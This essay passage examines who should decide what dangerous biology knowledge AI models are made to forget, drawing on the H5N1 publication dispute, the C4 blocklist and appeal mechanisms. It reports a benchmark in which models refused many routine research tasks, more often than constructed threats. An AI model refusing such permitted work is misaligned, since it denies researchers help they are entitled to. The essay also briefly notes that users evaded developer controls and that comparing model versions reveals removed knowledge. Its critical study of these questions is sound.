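Developers have commercial reasons both to restrict access to models and to open it. A company can present strict rules as safety measures when they also make it harder for rivals to compete. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced this accusation in July 2026 after his company declined to join an industry letter defending open-weight models. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he denies ever advocating a ban. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), praises open-source software as a shared foundation of knowledge. Its signatories include Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on. These interests don't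 show that either side is wrong, but they are a reason not to leave the decision to either.

Amodei proposes requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. In an argument published by Anthropic, he says tests should settle whether biology favours attackers. He suspects it does, because a vaccine takes years to deploy. Tests can improve estimates of the danger, but people would still have to decide how much vaccine research is worth giving up to reduce it.

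Governments can set binding rules for every developer in their territory, but they may depend on those companies for expertise and money. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. If it also advised on what models should forget, up to two-thirds of its money would come from companies affected by its advice.

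Governments could also use the power for other ends. AE Studio's chief executive wrote in an opinion article that GRAM could route "even antisemitism" into a compartment and remove it. *Wrong Answer* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site that attacks the article, asks who gets to define a dangerous capability and whether criticism of the government might be next. The experiments in the GRAM paper's main text cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp and children's stories, not antisemitism. But the blogger's worry is reasonable, because the method works from labels and would treat a label for dissent like any other. One protection would be a law limiting removal to knowledge about mass-casualty weapons.

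The public has the strongest claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, since its members would die in a pandemic or go without a medicine. A panel of ordinary citizens could sensibly make that decision after hearing from experts. It could leave virologists to judge whether a particular paper on viral proteins is dangerous, which the public has the weakest claim to decide. People in other countries would still have no say in rules that apply to them, unless several countries set the rules together.

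### The H5N1 papers

Scientists and officials have already tried to share dangerous biology with some people and not others, in a dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu. By 2011, the virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin separately made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both groups. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

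The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the US government, reviewed the papers. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the main findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government planned a channel through which people with a legitimate need, such as officials tracking the virus, could get the full versions. The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers back while the argument continued. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, and the pause ended up lasting a year.

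Nobody set up a way to share the papers' details only with chosen recipients. In February, the World Health Organization brought together a small group, mostly flu researchers and health officials, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They didn't think anyone could quickly work out who should receive the details and on what conditions. US officials also found that export-control and freedom-of-information laws made it hard to restrict the details in this way.

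The board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised versions made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died. The board judged that the information would not immediately enable misuse, that knowing the mutations could help countries recognise a dangerous strain, and that secrecy could damage the international cooperation that flu monitoring depends on. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

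The board may have sensibly changed its mind after getting better information. A less flattering explanation is that it gave up on redaction partly because limited access had proved impractical. Board member Michael Osterholm complained afterwards that the March meeting's agenda had favoured publication. The NIH had paid for the research and also administered the board.

A company that hosts its own model controls the accounts, so it already has the channel for granting access that the US government lacked. It would still have to decide who qualifies, and the 2012 plan stalled on that question. The board also had advantages that a developer won't. Its members had read both papers closely, and the scientists could answer objections and revise. A developer that filters pretraining data classifies millions of texts by machine, and the person who wrote a deleted web page never hears about it.

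### Who bears the errors

A filter's mistakes can fall mostly on one group of people. The standard example is C4, a collection of web pages used to train several earlier language models. Its creators deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, many of them sexual. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that this blocklist disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people.

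The blocklist cut the collection from about 395 million pages to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the text. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones about 430. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so a rule that looks neutral removed long pages disproportionately. The developers wanted to remove offensive language and probably did not intend to remove any group's writing.

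Modern weapons filters target technical material and are much more careful than a list of rude words, but studies of them have mostly measured losses by academic subject, not by who wrote the deleted text or who needs it. The pathogens on official control lists often circulate in poorer countries. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist included "microcephaly", the condition that Zika virus caused in many babies in Brazil, although their second-stage classifier could still keep a harmless page. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist responding to the Nigerian government's call for a Lassa fever vaccine asks what happens when safeguards also restrict legitimate work. A researcher in a country without Lassa fever can more easily do without knowledge about the disease.

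Newer evidence about refusals shows that safeguards can block legitimate research while letting threatening requests through. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested models on 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that imitate threats, all written by 14 experts. When asked directly to do the tasks, models refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine ones and between 1 and 62 percent of the threatening ones. LatchBio reports that they refused legitimate research more often than the constructed threats. The company sells software to biologists, so it has an interest in looser safeguards, and refusals are a different mechanism from forgetting. Still, a developer who built a forget set with the same sense of what looks dangerous could repeat these errors, and users would have no way to appeal.

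Removing too little knowledge also harms people unequally. If a model helps start a pandemic, people without good hospitals or early vaccines are likely to suffer most. So concern for poorer countries isn't by itself a reason to remove less. It is a reason to find out who loses from each kind of error, for instance by comparing the share of harmless text that a filter deletes across languages, regions and diseases.

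### Deciding without agreement

People will keep disagreeing about how to weigh scientific freedom against a small chance of catastrophe, even with better measurements. Hospitals and insurers face a similar problem when they decide which treatments to fund. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed that such decisions can be legitimate even to people who dislike them, if the decision-makers publish their reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, allow appeals, and have someone enforce these conditions.

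Published criteria for selective forgetting would cover the categories of knowledge removed, the reasons and threshold for removal, and the losses measured in neighbouring fields. A virologist could then argue that a category is too broad, and a biosecurity expert that it is too narrow. Without published criteria, a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the developer removed the knowledge or the model never learned it.

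An appeal could concern either the user or the knowledge. A virologist who fails the vetting can ask for a second review, and with GRAM the developer could grant access by switching on a module. OpenAI's terms for trusted access set out no appeal and let the company suspend or end access "in its sole discretion". A developer who suspects misuse may have to act within hours, so it needs some discretion, but somebody outside the company could still review the suspension later. The New York Times reports that Anthropic banned the accounts behind the suspicious research it disclosed in September 2026 while still uncertain of the scientists' aims. Those users had evaded its controls, which is a good reason for a ban, but a user banned only because their topic was alarming would have a stronger claim to a hearing.

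An appeal over what was labelled dangerous takes longer to satisfy. If a developer has mislabelled a harmless area of immunology, it can't move that area out of the module until the next training run. In the meantime, it could give affected users the module or train the missing texts back into a copy of the model. An outside panel with members from the affected field and from biosecurity could hear these appeals.

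Every removal should also have a review date, because the facts behind it change. A new treatment can make a pathogen less dangerous, and a rival's open-weight model can make the knowledge available to everyone. Better models can also make a previously harmless text useful for causing harm. Without a review date, a cautious rule tends to become permanent, because officials who lift a restriction risk being blamed for a disaster, while those who keep it are rarely blamed for the research it prevents.

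The precautionary argument for starting with the restricted version is that the developer can relax it later, so the argument depends on the developer being ready to do so. If the developer has discarded the filtered texts and set no review date, the restriction is reversible only in theory. Even if it is later relaxed, the delay can harm people, such as patients who die while the panel deliberates.

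### What to publish

Published criteria can also create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, by pointing attackers to the most dangerous knowledge. The H5N1 board ran into this problem when it called for redaction and so revealed which details it thought worth hiding.

The risk of publishing the criteria depends on how detailed they are. An attacker learns almost nothing from an announcement that a model lacks advanced virology. They learn more from a list of several thousand technical terms, and a ranking of particular experiments by danger could save them months of reading. Developers can therefore publish the categories, the reasons, the error rates and the results of appeals, and show the detailed list only to outside reviewers who agree to keep it secret. The WMDP Benchmark did something similar with its most sensitive questions.

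Secret lists of deleted texts make abuse easier, so the reviewers need to be able to object publicly. They could report that a category contains political material, or that a tenth of the deleted texts are about ordinary vaccines, without naming any dangerous text.

Secrecy also protects less than it seems to when several versions of a model are in use, because anyone with access to two of them can ask both the same questions and see where the answers differ. A vetted user could find the limits of a virology module this way, and someone without access could get a rougher idea of them by comparing the public version with a rival's model. A developer should assume that a determined attacker can learn roughly where the limits are, and should not hide them from the scientists who have to work with them.
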